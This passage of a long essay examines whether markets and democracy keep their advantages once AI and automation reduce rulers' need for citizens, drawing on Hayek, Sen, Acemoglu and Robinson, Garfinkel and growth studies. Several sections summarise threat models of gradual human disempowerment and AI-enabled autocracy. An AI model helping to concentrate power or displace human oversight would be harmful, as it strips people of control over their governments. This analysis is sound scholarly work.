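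The most radical claim is that some of the facts a planner would need don't yet exist. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Lynne Kiesling gives the example of a can of sparkling water. Most people couldn't say in advance what they would pay for it, but they find out when they have walked five miles on a hot day and see one on sale for $1.49. If Kiesling is right, a planner who surveyed everyone beforehand would collect answers that people made up on the spot. She notes that Hayek developed this idea fully only in the 1960s. In *The Economic Calculation Debate*, Kirzner says the dispute with Lange pushed the Austrians to explain how markets work as a process, which Mises had not emphasised in 1920.

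Cottrell and Cockshott reply that a socialist state could experiment as well as private owners can. It could set aside part of its labour for new products and processes, and let two or more agencies fund them, so that an inventor rejected by one agency could try another. This is a fair answer to the claim that only the hope of a fortune produces new ideas. But it works by reintroducing several independent decision-makers, and the state would still have to close failed projects, including those with powerful supporters.

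### Policies without a price

Much of what a government does has no price, so people cannot use prices to judge whether a war or a school reform was a mistake. The philosopher Karl Popper offered an account of how free societies discover such mistakes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, published in the same year as Hayek's essay on knowledge, he argued that philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule and should instead ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

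Popper treated a policy much as a scientist treats a hypothesis. It will have effects that its makers didn't foresee, and the people who suffer from them are usually the first to know. Reforms should therefore be small enough for people to see what went wrong and reverse them. Free criticism exposes the error, and elections let people peacefully remove a government that refuses to correct it. Each is much weaker without the other, because citizens who can complain but not vote depend on the ruler's goodwill, and voters who have heard no criticism may not know whom to blame.

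The security specialist Bruce Schneier made a similar argument in *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2023). He described democracy as an information system that gathers feedback on its own decisions, and said that autocracies have no reliable way of doing this. He also said that existing democracies do it badly. An election every four years between two parties carries far less information than a price that moves every hour. Popper's argument still holds, because voters can dismiss a government that most of them want gone without agreeing on what they want.

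### Famine and the free press

The most famous evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. His work on the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed some two to three million people, shows why a market alone would not prevent one. According to Sen, Bengal did not have drastically less food that year than in earlier years without famine, but a wartime boom pushed the price of rice beyond what farm labourers could afford. The price reflected only the demand of people with money to spend, so it did not register the hunger of everyone else.

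Preventing such a famine is often cheap, because the government can pay for public works so that the poor can buy food. But officials have to know that people are starving, which newspapers help them learn, and they need a reason to act, which voters give them. Bengal's British rulers did not depend on Indian votes, and the press was slow to describe the famine openly. After Ian Stephens, the editor of the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman*, published photographs of the famine and angry editorials about it, Parliament in London took up the issue and relief finally expanded.

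During the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. Sen puts the deaths at close to 30 million and reports that, at the height of the famine, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. In 1962, Mao told party officials that without democracy the leadership would not understand what was happening below.

Critics of Sen's rule have pointed to deadly food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both countries had multiparty elections. Whether these cases refute the rule depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy, but the rule would lose its force if defenders reclassified every apparent counterexample. Sen himself stressed that democracy is less effective at preventing ordinary deaths than famines. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate, which was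 higher than China's, killed as many extra people every eight years or so as China's famine had killed in total. Journalists and voters respond much more readily to a sudden disaster than to children who are a little underfed every year.

### Why rulers hear what they want to hear

The Chinese grain figures show how a ruler can be badly misinformed even when nobody tells a big lie. Suppose a harvest report passes through four levels of officials, each of whom adds 10 per cent to look competent. If the true harvest is 100, the capital receives a figure of 146.

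Citizens also misrepresent what they want because of social or political pressure. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, and he used a simple model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents. In the model, each of ten citizens will protest only when enough others are already protesting. The numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first citizen protests alone, but nobody joins her because everyone else requires at least two protesters, so the country looks calm.

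Now suppose one of the citizens who required two other protesters becomes slightly angrier and requires only one. He joins the first protester, which makes two, and this is enough for the next citizen to join. The protest grows until nine of the ten are in the street. Before it began, the ruler saw one dissident in either case. He could not have told a stable country from one on the edge of revolt, and neither could the citizens, since each was hiding his views from the others.

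Repression makes this worse. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about how much support he has, because disloyal generals praise him just as loyal ones do. The economist Ronald Wintrobe calls this the *dictator's dilemma*. He argued that dictators respond partly by paying for loyalty, and often pay more than they would need to if they knew who was loyal.

Elected leaders also attract flatterers, but their opponents gain by publishing bad news and can do so without going to prison. This gives a democracy an advantage in finding out about failures, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix them.

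### How far does the argument reach?

The tin example supports markets more directly than democracy, because nobody in it needs a vote. A ruler who found Hayek convincing could free prices and protect factory owners while keeping censorship. Sen and Kuran give him reasons to worry about censorship, but he might look for a remedy short of giving up power. He could let journalists report crop failures but not his family's bank accounts, or commission secret opinion polls, although people who fear him may lie to pollsters too.

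Large companies are an obvious challenge to the case for markets. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate people so well. Inside a firm, a worker usually changes departments because his boss tells him to. Coase answered that using a market has costs, since people must find out prices and negotiate contracts. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the work from outside. Schneier points to Walmart and Amazon as evidence that large, centrally planned units can now compete.

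But a company's head office, unlike a planning ministry, has market prices to work with, and Mises had pointed out that a big company needs them even to judge its own branches. In Coase's argument, the choice between planning and trading still depends on which costs less, so a technology that made internal coordination cheaper would move the boundary between them.

A society can use knowledge well and still be unjust. Hayek linked the use of knowledge to freedom, because people can fully use what they know only if they can choose their own pursuits. But the market rewards those who are allowed to take part. In the 1850s, merchants in Liverpool adjusted their orders to news of the American cotton harvest, and planters in Mississippi, who forced enslaved people to pick the cotton, watched the Liverpool price when they decided how much to grow.

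## Did rulers accept liberal institutions because they needed their people?

Hayek's argument doesn't explain why rulers ever let people vote them out. According to the main rival account, liberal institutions are largely concessions that people could demand because rulers needed their work. For most of history, a government depended on its subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight, and on some of them to help it govern.

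The bargain would also explain why freer states tended to be stronger. A state that had given its people rights could draw on willing taxpayers, educated workers and soldiers who thought the country was theirs.

### The king who couldn't see the harvest

David Stasavage, a political scientist who wrote *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), traces the bargain back thousands of years. He calls a society an *early democracy* if its rulers needed people's active consent, usually given through a council, even if it held no elections. In *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*, an interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, he explained that the Huron of north-eastern America had councils for each village, each tribe and the whole confederation. A village that disliked a decision could generally stay out of it. In parts of precolonial Africa where land was plentiful, people could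 leave a bad chief and settle elsewhere.

In Stasavage's account, early democracy died out as societies grew, as people found it harder to leave, and as rulers acquired new ways of monitoring production. Suppose a king wants a tenth of a valley's grain but doesn't know whether it has produced 1,000 sacks or 2,000. If he demands 100, he may get half of what he could have. If he demands 200 after a bad harvest, people may starve or flee. The villagers know the true figure. Their council could tell him and collect the tax, but the council might ask him to end a war first. Once he has his own surveyors and tax collectors, he no longer needs the council.

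The two accounts are connected because the dispersed knowledge that makes planning difficult also gives bargaining power to the people who hold it. A technology that let rulers observe production centrally would make planning easier and remove one reason for them to seek their people's consent.

Stasavage mainly contrasts China with Europe. Both had commercial revolutions in the Middle Ages, but China's Song dynasty officials could tax trade in the cities directly. European monarchs had very few officials, so they had to ask lords and towns for money, and the assemblies where they asked grew into parliaments. The contrast is suggestive, but China's oldest written records show no councils, so we can't tell whether a bureaucracy displaced them there. Consent in medieval Europe also came mostly from elites.

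Bureaucracy does not always destroy consent. England built a large tax bureaucracy in the eighteenth century, when Parliament was already strong enough to control it. Stasavage concludes that the order in which the two develop matters, and that a modern democracy needs a reasonably capable state to carry out what voters decide.

### Why give poor people the vote?

Parliaments of lords and merchants did not give labourers the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson asked why a rich elite would share power with people who were likely to tax it. They argued that the elite extended the vote because it feared revolution and the poor would not have believed a mere promise of money.

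Suppose, in their model, that 80 per cent of people are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the rich earn 300 each. The highest workable tax rate is 25 per cent, because above that people would switch to work that the government can't tax. The government shares the revenue equally among everyone. A revolution would destroy 52 per cent of the economy, and the poor would divide the rest.

| Outcome | Each poor person gets | Each rich person gets |
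|---|---|---|
| The elite rules and shares nothing | 50 | 300 |
| The government taxes at 25 per cent and shares the revenue | 62.5 | 250 |
| Revolution | 60 | 0 |

In a year when the poor could revolt, the elite would be willing to pay the tax. But if a revolt is possible only one year in ten, the elite will stop paying whenever the danger passes. A poor person would then average about 51 a year, and would do better to revolt while he can. Giving him the vote solves the problem, because poor voters can set the tax every year. They get more than a revolution would bring, and the rich keep 250 instead of losing everything.

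A stronger threat of revolt can make the elite less likely to grant the vote. If the poor could revolt nine years in ten, the elite would have to pay them in all of those years. The poor would then average more than 61 and could accept this without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, responded with a welfare state.

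Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927. That fits the model, although the First World War also raised taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: elites adopted Enlightenment values, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but argue that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to the poor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

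In the example, a fairly small change would end the bargain. If a revolution left 39 per cent of the economy standing instead of 48, each poor person would get less than 50 from revolting, and the elite would not need to concede anything. Automated police might have this effect by making revolts bloodier and more destructive.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) published a simpler version of the model when it awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics prize. This version bears on Stasavage's point about monitoring. People can retreat into informal work, which is harder to tax but pays less, say three-quarters as much as ordinary work. If they can hide 80 per cent of what they earn from it, they will revolt only when more than 60 per cent of the economy would survive the revolt. If they can hide only 20 per cent because officials see more, they will revolt when more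 than 15 per cent would survive, since they have so little left to lose. Better information therefore lets the ruler collect more tax but doesn't protect him from revolt. To rule without consent, he must also reduce what people would gain by revolting.

### Garfinkel's valley

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Ben Garfinkel (2021), a researcher on AI governance, asks what would happen to this bargain if machines could do all the work. He notes that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Other trends that lasted about two centuries have reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece and of witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

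He then uses Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to explain why industrialisation helped. A landlord had good reason to fear voters, who could break up his estate and farm the pieces. A car factory is worth much less if it is broken up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. The factory owner also gains from schools that train his workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, states armed them in mass armies, and unrest in one place could disrupt a long supply chain.

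Full automation would undo much of this. People without jobs cannot stop production by striking, and a government with automated soldiers does not need to persuade conscripts to fight. Elites would also have more to fear from voters. If most people lived on welfare and a few on investments, voters could demand a large share of those investments without much harm to production, and the owners could hardly claim to have earned them by working. Garfinkel sees the present, between industrialisation and automation, as unusually good for democracy.

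Garfinkel first gave a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, assuming that people still existed and largely governed themselves. He later lowered this to 65 per cent and called the figure "mostly made-up". He bases it mainly on how rare democracy has been, and only partly on the argument about automation. Stasavage's early democracies make democracy look less rare, though Garfinkel notes that they tended to appear where states were small and weak. He leaves out foraging bands, which he describes as fairly egalitarian, because they weren't states.

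Garfinkel also suggests that full automation could help democracy in some ways. Elites might mind redistribution less if everyone were vastly richer. Machines could also protect elections by reliably counting votes and enforcing the law, though they could enforce a dictator's orders reliably too.

### Losing influence without a coup

In Garfinkel's story, elites stop making concessions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone deciding to take it from them. The paper argues that people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions can't run without them. The unintended influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

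A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and may stand aside if the government mistreats the people they come from. Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply a harsh rule. If AI systems produced the revenue, guarded the government and processed the cases, all of these checks would weaken.

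Competition would drive the change, because a ministry or army that handed more work to AI would gain an advantage over rivals that kept people in charge. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws, until neither voters nor politicians had much control over what the state did. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument is careful about mechanisms but has little direct evidence, because no state has yet replaced its people with AI. For states, their closest comparison is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens.

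*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, centres on that comparison. They argue that powerful organisations look after people who bring in taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power. An oil state needs only enough workers to extract and ship the oil, so it gains little from better schools. AI could be worse than oil. It won't run out, so rulers would have no long-term reason to develop other industries, and it could replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still has to keep loyal.

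But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of oil states such as Oman also live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for Oman.

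Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine worry that a ruler can withdraw benefits once the threat has passed, and that surveillance and cheap drones might remove it permanently. This is the problem Acemoglu and Robinson describe, that a ruler's promise to keep providing benefits is not believable. Oman's sultan also provided clinics without giving up power, so a ruler may keep feeding and treating his people without ever letting them vote.

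### Six advantages, and what automation does to them

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reviews the literature on why modern democracies arose and why they lasted. The first three rows of the table cover why they arose, and the other rows cover why they lasted.

| Factor | How it helped democracy | Possible effect of automation |
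|---|---|---|
| Growth with more equality | The rich had less to fear from poor voters | Growth continues, but inequality may rise |
| Mass armies | Governments offered votes in return for service | Drones reduce the need for soldiers |
| Educated workers | Elites gained from schooling, and workers could bargain | Employers need fewer skilled people |
| Innovation and growth | Democracies may invent more, though studies disagree | AI may invent as well under any regime |
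| Success in war | Democracies chose wars carefully and had motivated soldiers | Automated weapons need no motivation |
| Better decisions | Leaders had better information | Autocracies can process far more data centrally |

Von Knebel finds reason for concern in every row. He thinks the advantage in decision-making is the most likely to vanish, so his review supports the knowledge account as well as the dependence account. But in the two routes to autocracy he finds most plausible, rulers come to depend less on their people. The first combines rising inequality with less need for workers, and in the second, armies no longer need large numbers of citizens.

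The review questions whether fear of revolt drove democratisation, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test of Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, which concerns whether the poor can organise, not how many guns they own. Von Knebel also cites their work approvingly, including its quotation from Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, who said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

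Von Knebel puts more weight on war, since European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. The timing suggests that rulers may have granted the vote in return for fighting, but wars also topple governments and bring new parties to power, which could also explain the reforms. He acknowledges that modern democracy is too young to provide many cases to generalise from.

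### Two ways to break the match

If dispersed knowledge explains the match, AI breaks it by giving the centre better information, which is how Bracken's ministry overtook Aster. But if the explanation is that rulers depended on their people, AI can break the match even if central planning works no better than it did in the Soviet Union. Bracken's rulers could leave the economy to competing firms staffed by machines, tax those firms, guard themselves with drones and ignore everyone else.

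| | Rulers still need people | Machines replace people |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning stays inefficient** | Both supports hold | Markets survive, but elections lose their backing |
| **Planning becomes efficient** | Markets lose their edge, but workers can still bargain | Both supports are gone |

Proof that no computer could ever plan an economy would support the case for markets but not the case for elections. Even a country that planned its economy very well would have to keep its nurses, engineers and soldiers willing to do their jobs, as long as it relied on humans for that work.

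Technology changed whom rulers needed long before computers. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron let states arm much of the population, and power spread more widely.

If rights no longer produced better workers and soldiers, Aster might lose its advantage over Bracken without falling behind. But Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens has less left to invest than a rival that abandons its own. If Aster spent 30 per cent of its output on people who no longer produced anything, and Bracken put the same share into factories and weapons, Aster would be in serious trouble. However, Bracken's rulers might well spend the money on palaces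 for themselves, since nobody could stop them.

### Rights that outlived the need for them

Norway is a counterexample to the resource curse. According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and mining provides about a third of the government's revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Yet Norway is one of the world's richest democracies, and the Congo is one of the five poorest countries. Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' revenues come to resemble those of resource states, but this measure barely distinguishes Norway from the Congo.

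Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press before it found oil. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) gives a formal argument that this order matters because leaders who were unconstrained before they came to rely on resource money have little incentive to accept constraints afterwards. England's Parliament was likewise established before its tax bureaucracy. Most published studies find that oil harms democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only in certain places or since the price rises of the 1970s.

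Established democracies may therefore withstand AI revenue better than the comparison with Equatorial Guinea suggests. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its courts and army. Norway is therefore good evidence about a state that needs its people somewhat less, but not about one that doesn't need them at all.

Rich democracies also look after many people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight, yet parties compete hard for their votes. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. The need for soldiers may have helped young Americans win the vote, but they kept it after the draft ended in 1973.

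Elites may also have less reason to take the vote back than Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies. Stasavage, drawing on his work with Kenneth Scheve, says the data show no general tendency for democracy to reduce inequality. He thinks nineteenth-century elites were terrified of democracy at first and relaxed when it cost them less than they expected. If so, rising inequality need not end democracy, although people may like their democracy less.

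It is uncertain how long rights can last once rulers no longer need to grant them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can't take the vote back, reasoning that people are harder to exclude once they have formed parties. When a reader made a similar point to Garfinkel, he doubted that this would protect democracy for centuries after the original conditions had gone. Von Knebel cites research finding that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they have started sliding towards autocracy.

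A government that loses an election today has to leave partly because soldiers, police and officials would stop obeying it if it stayed. Even if most people had no jobs, as long as humans still filled those posts, a defeated president who wanted to stay would have to persuade thousands of them to break the law. If the army were automated, he might need only the few people who control it.

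## Does history show that liberal societies are more effective?

If free countries use knowledge better, and get more out of people whose consent they need, they should have outdone their rivals long before AI. If they didn't, there is no link between liberal institutions and effectiveness for AI to break. The historical record strongly supports markets, but the evidence that contested elections make a country richer or stronger is thinner and more disputed.

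### Fukuyama's claim and Gat's reply

A few months before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy had no serious ideological rival left. *The End of History Revisited* (Mounk, 2020) traces his argument to the claim that military competition favours societies that adopt the scientific method. Science, in his account, makes economies more complex, and markets coordinate complex economies better than planners do. But Fukuyama knew that Singapore had grown rich without becoming a liberal democracy, so he added another force, the desire for recognition. People want governments to treat them as adults of equal standing, and he thought only liberal democracy does this for everyone.

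The points about science and markets concern effectiveness. The desire for recognition may explain why people want democracy and why it lasts, but a country whose citizens all feel respected can still lose a war. Mounk points out that if Fukuyama is right, people in democracies should value them. But surveys in countries from Britain to Australia found citizens becoming more critical of democracy and more open to authoritarian alternatives. It is unclear how much this matters, because *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) found little evidence that falling public support had brought down democracies in the past.

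Azar Gat, who studies war at Tel Aviv University, doubted that the victories of 1918, 1945 and 1989 revealed much about democracy. In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007), he argued that communism lost the Cold War because its economic system wasted resources. Germany and Japan had efficient capitalist economies but lost, in his view, because they were medium-sized countries fighting a much larger coalition, which in the Second World War included Stalin's Soviet Union. Gat thinks liberal democracy might well have lost without the United States, which was stronger throughout the century than the next two powers combined.

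He also rejects the idea that free people fought harder. Fascism inspired more enthusiasm than democracy in the 1930s, and from 1942 Germany caught up with and then overtook the democracies in the share of output it devoted to the war. Liberal institutions alone cannot explain America's size either, since Canada, Australia and New Zealand had similar institutions but not nearly as much good land.

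Some of Gat's evidence counts against his argument. German arms production was slack from 1940 to 1942, when more weapons might have defeated the Soviet Union, partly, he says, because Hitler set rival officials against one another. That was a fault of the regime and had nothing to do with Germany's size. The Nazis also drove out Jewish physicists, some of whom helped to build the American atomic bomb. And Gat accepts that liberal institutions helped the United States to grow by attracting immigrants. Still, no country in the world wars had both Germany's institutions and America's resources, so we can't know from those wars how such a country would have done.

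### Do democracies grow faster?

Between 1960 and 2010, income per person averaged about $8,100 in democracies and $2,100 elsewhere. This gap doesn't show that democracy makes countries rich, because being rich also helps democracies survive. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, estimated that an electoral democracy has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years if its income per person is $1,000, and a 97 per cent chance if it is $20,000. Rich democracies would therefore accumulate over time even if elections did nothing for growth.

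*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to separate cause from effect. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, during which there were 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it.

Income tends to dip just before a country democratises, since economic crises help to bring down dictators. A simple comparison of before and after might credit democracy with the recovery, or blame it for a slump that began under the old regime. To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated each country's income in a given year from five things:

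- whether the country was a democracy
- its income in each of the previous four years
- a fixed term for the country, which absorbs lasting differences such as geography
- a term for the year, which absorbs worldwide booms and slumps
- chance.

In effect, they compared countries whose incomes had recently followed similar paths, only some of which had democratised.

In their preferred version, democracy raises income by about 0.79 per cent in the first year, and roughly 96.3 per cent of any gain carries over from each year to the next. The total gain therefore builds towards 0.79 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21 per cent, with most of it arriving within 25 to 30 years. The 95 per cent range is wide, from about 7 to 35 per cent. They got similar results when they matched each new democracy with non-democracies that had similar recent incomes, and when they used regional waves of democratisation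 to predict which countries would change.

A gain of 20 per cent over 25 years adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth during that period, and then the extra growth stops. A country that stayed autocratic would end up about 17 per cent poorer than it could have been. Its citizens would have good reason to mind, but a larger population could easily make up for the lost income in a contest with a rival state.

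### What happened when others checked

The estimate assumes that the countries that democratised were not already on a different path for other reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues report in a footnote that the long-run gain fell from 21 to 6 per cent when they allowed each country its own steady trend.

Other economists have re-estimated the effect with the same data. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected a bias in the standard methods and found a much larger gain. Eberhardt, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, found the result sensitive to dropping a few observations. He then let the effect differ between countries and found a gain about half as large. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) allowed for hidden shocks that hit some countries harder than others, such as a change in world demand that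 matters more to exporters. With four years of past income included, the gain fell from 22 per cent to between 12 and 19 per cent.

Pesaran and Smith (2026) make the most recent challenge in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*. They first reproduced the original result using the 148 countries with long enough records. Then they dropped the assumption that world technology raises every country's income at the same rate. An economy that is more open to foreign ideas, for example, might pull further ahead every year whether or not it is a democracy. Once they allowed for such differences, the estimated effect of democracy shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that the effect is zero, because about half the countries in the data never changed between democracy and autocracy, which leaves the more flexible method little variation from which to estimate the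 effect.

Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, found the opposite for this century. They compared growth in 164 countries between 2001 and 2019. To separate cause from effect, they predicted each country's democracy score from five sets of historical facts, including how many European settlers had died there and which European legal system it had inherited. They found that a score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, lowered annual growth by about 2 percentage points.

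That number is hard to believe. Narita and Sudo put the United States three standard deviations above China, which would mean that democracy lowered American growth by about 6 percentage points a year. American growth in those years was about 2 per cent, so with China's political system the United States would have grown at about 8 per cent, faster than any economy at its level of income has sustained for two decades. They admit that none of their historical measures is ideal, and whatever allowed Europeans to settle in a country could have affected its growth in many ways other than through democracy. But their paper is a good reason not to assume that a gain estimated mostly from the late twentieth century must continue.

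Researchers can also study a single country. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) estimated that Benin, which democratised in the early 1990s, was considerably better off by 2018 than it would have been under its old regime. But the result for Benin alone does not show whether a larger or richer country would gain as much.

Most of the estimates are positive, but they tend to shrink as researchers allow for more differences between countries. The best reading seems to be a modest gain, though I would not put much weight on any single figure.

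### Dictators' results, real and reported

Autocracies vary widely in economic growth, which can't be seen from their average. South Korea under military-backed rule grew at a rate few democracies have matched, while income per person in Zaire fell by more than half under Mobutu Sese Seko. In a 2005 study, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined growth after leaders died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. They found that growth often changed after an autocrat died, but much less after a democratic leader did.

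This variation matters because a country competes with particular rivals, not with an average. Suppose ten democracies each grow by 1 to 3 per cent a year, while growth in ten autocracies ranges from −4 to 7 per cent. The average democracy may do better, but the fastest-growing country is an autocracy, and it is the one the democracies have to worry about. Its lead may not last, though. If it depended on an unusually able ruler, his successor is likely to be a worse one whom voters cannot remove.

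Autocracies may also overstate their economic growth. In a 2022 study, the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which a statistics office cannot alter. He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4 per cent would report 5.4 per cent.

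Martínez tested whether the gap arises because autocracies produce more output for each extra lamp, for example because they have different industries. He found that such explanations did not remove the gap, and that it was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. If he is right, studies based on official figures understate the advantage of democracy, and part of the harm that Narita and Sudo attribute to democracy may reflect other governments' exaggerated figures.

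### Do democracies win wars?

In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won about three-quarters of the wars they fought against other states since 1816.

| | Democracies won | Dictatorships won |
|---|---|---|
| Wars they started | 93% | 60% |
| Wars in which they were targets | 63% | 34% |

Reiter and Stam thought that elected leaders are more cautious about starting wars because voters punish defeat, and that soldiers from democracies show more initiative. They found little evidence that democracies win because they are richer or because they help one another.

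Choosing wars carefully is an advantage, but a country that starts only easy wars can have an excellent record and still lose when a strong opponent attacks it. Aster, the invented liberal society, would learn more from the bottom row. The 93 per cent figure is also based on only about fifteen cases, so two more defeats would have lowered it to 80 per cent.

Alexander Downes, another political scientist, re-examined the data in 2009. Reiter and Stam had left out draws and had counted states that joined a war already under way as targets. When Downes included draws and put the joiners in a separate category, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also described how Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 despite poor prospects, partly because he feared that abandoning it would hurt him politically at home. Concern about voters can therefore lead leaders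 into losing wars as well as keep them out.

Foreign armies have rarely ended a democracy. Treisman counted democratic breakdowns under three definitions of democracy. Under the two that reach back to the early nineteenth century, invasion accounts for 8 and 10 per cent of breakdowns. Under the third, based on ratings that Freedom House began in 1972, it accounts for none. Nearly all the other breakdowns came from coups or from elected leaders who dismantled the system. Of the fourteen invasions he lists, Germany carried out nine, during or just before the two world wars, and Britain carried out three, against the Boer republics of southern Africa. Because one aggressor dominates the list, we can't use it to estimate how often a stronger autocracy would conquer a free country. But the breakdown counts do suggest that democracies have been in more danger from within than from foreign armies.

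### The Soviet Union

For several decades, central planning seemed to work. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly before the Second World War, though this caused terrible suffering, including millions of deaths from famine, and it outproduced Germany in tanks during the war. According to Western estimates, its economy grew by 5 or 6 per cent a year in the 1950s, as fast as many market economies. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, the best known in America, projected that Soviet output might overtake America's as early as 1984.

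Soviet growth then fell to around 2 per cent a year by the early 1980s. In a 1995 study, the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, once they accounted for investment and education. Planners could move peasants into factories and build steelworks to foreign designs, but they were much worse at finding new uses for the steel, which depends more on the dispersed knowledge Hayek described. Gat similarly argues that the system suited early industrialisation and mass production but was too rigid for the information age.

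Official Soviet figures were also misleading. The government claimed that national income had grown about ninetyfold since 1928, which would be nearly 8 per cent a year. In 1987 the journalist Vasily Selyunin and the economist Grigory Khanin estimated in a Moscow magazine that it had grown sixfold or sevenfold, or a little over 3 per cent a year.

The Soviet case is good evidence against planning but weaker evidence for elections, because the country lacked competitive markets, secure property, free speech and contested elections all at once. It also suggests that anyone who judges a rival system by twenty good years may be badly wrong.

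### China since 1978

China is a better test, because it changed its economic system but kept its political one. From 1978 the Communist Party let farming families keep what they grew beyond a quota, opened coastal zones to foreign investors, and gradually accepted private companies. It continued to ban rival parties. Over the next three decades the economy grew by an average of more than 9 per cent a year, according to official figures.

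China's growth is remarkable even if the reported rate is heavily discounted. An economy growing at 9 per cent a year becomes 13 times as large in thirty years. If the true rate were lower by the average amount Martínez found, it would be about 6.7 per cent, and the economy would still become seven times as large. His average may not fit China, but no plausible correction would make its growth a failure.

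China's growth shows that a large country can grow very fast for a long time without contested elections. But China is a poor argument for central planning, because its rapid growth began when the state gave up a good deal of control. It also started from extreme poverty, which Mao's policies had prolonged, and could copy techniques richer countries had already developed.

Gat saw China as a case the world wars had not tested, a large capitalist authoritarian power. He wrote in 2007 that even if China's total output passed America's in the 2020s, China would need several more decades to close the gap in income per person. Adjusted for price differences, China's output passed America's in the 2010s, but at market exchange rates it is still smaller, and income per person is about a sixth of the American level. Chinese firms nearly lead in some kinds of AI, but it is still unclear whether a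 one-party state can lead in most advanced industries.

South Korea and India also help to separate the effects of markets from those of elections, because changes in growth in both countries followed economic policy much more closely than voting. South Korea's economy overtook North Korea's while both were dictatorships. The South did not hold a free presidential election until 1987, so elections can't explain why it pulled ahead, although private firms and foreign trade can. India has held competitive elections for almost all of its history since independence, but its economy grew slowly while the government controlled much of industry through licences, and considerably faster after reforms in the 1980s and 1991.

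The governments of South Korea and China both steered cheap loans to favoured industries and protected some of them from imports. The two countries' success supports combining competition and private enterprise with an active state, rather than a textbook free market.

### Why so many countries tell us so little

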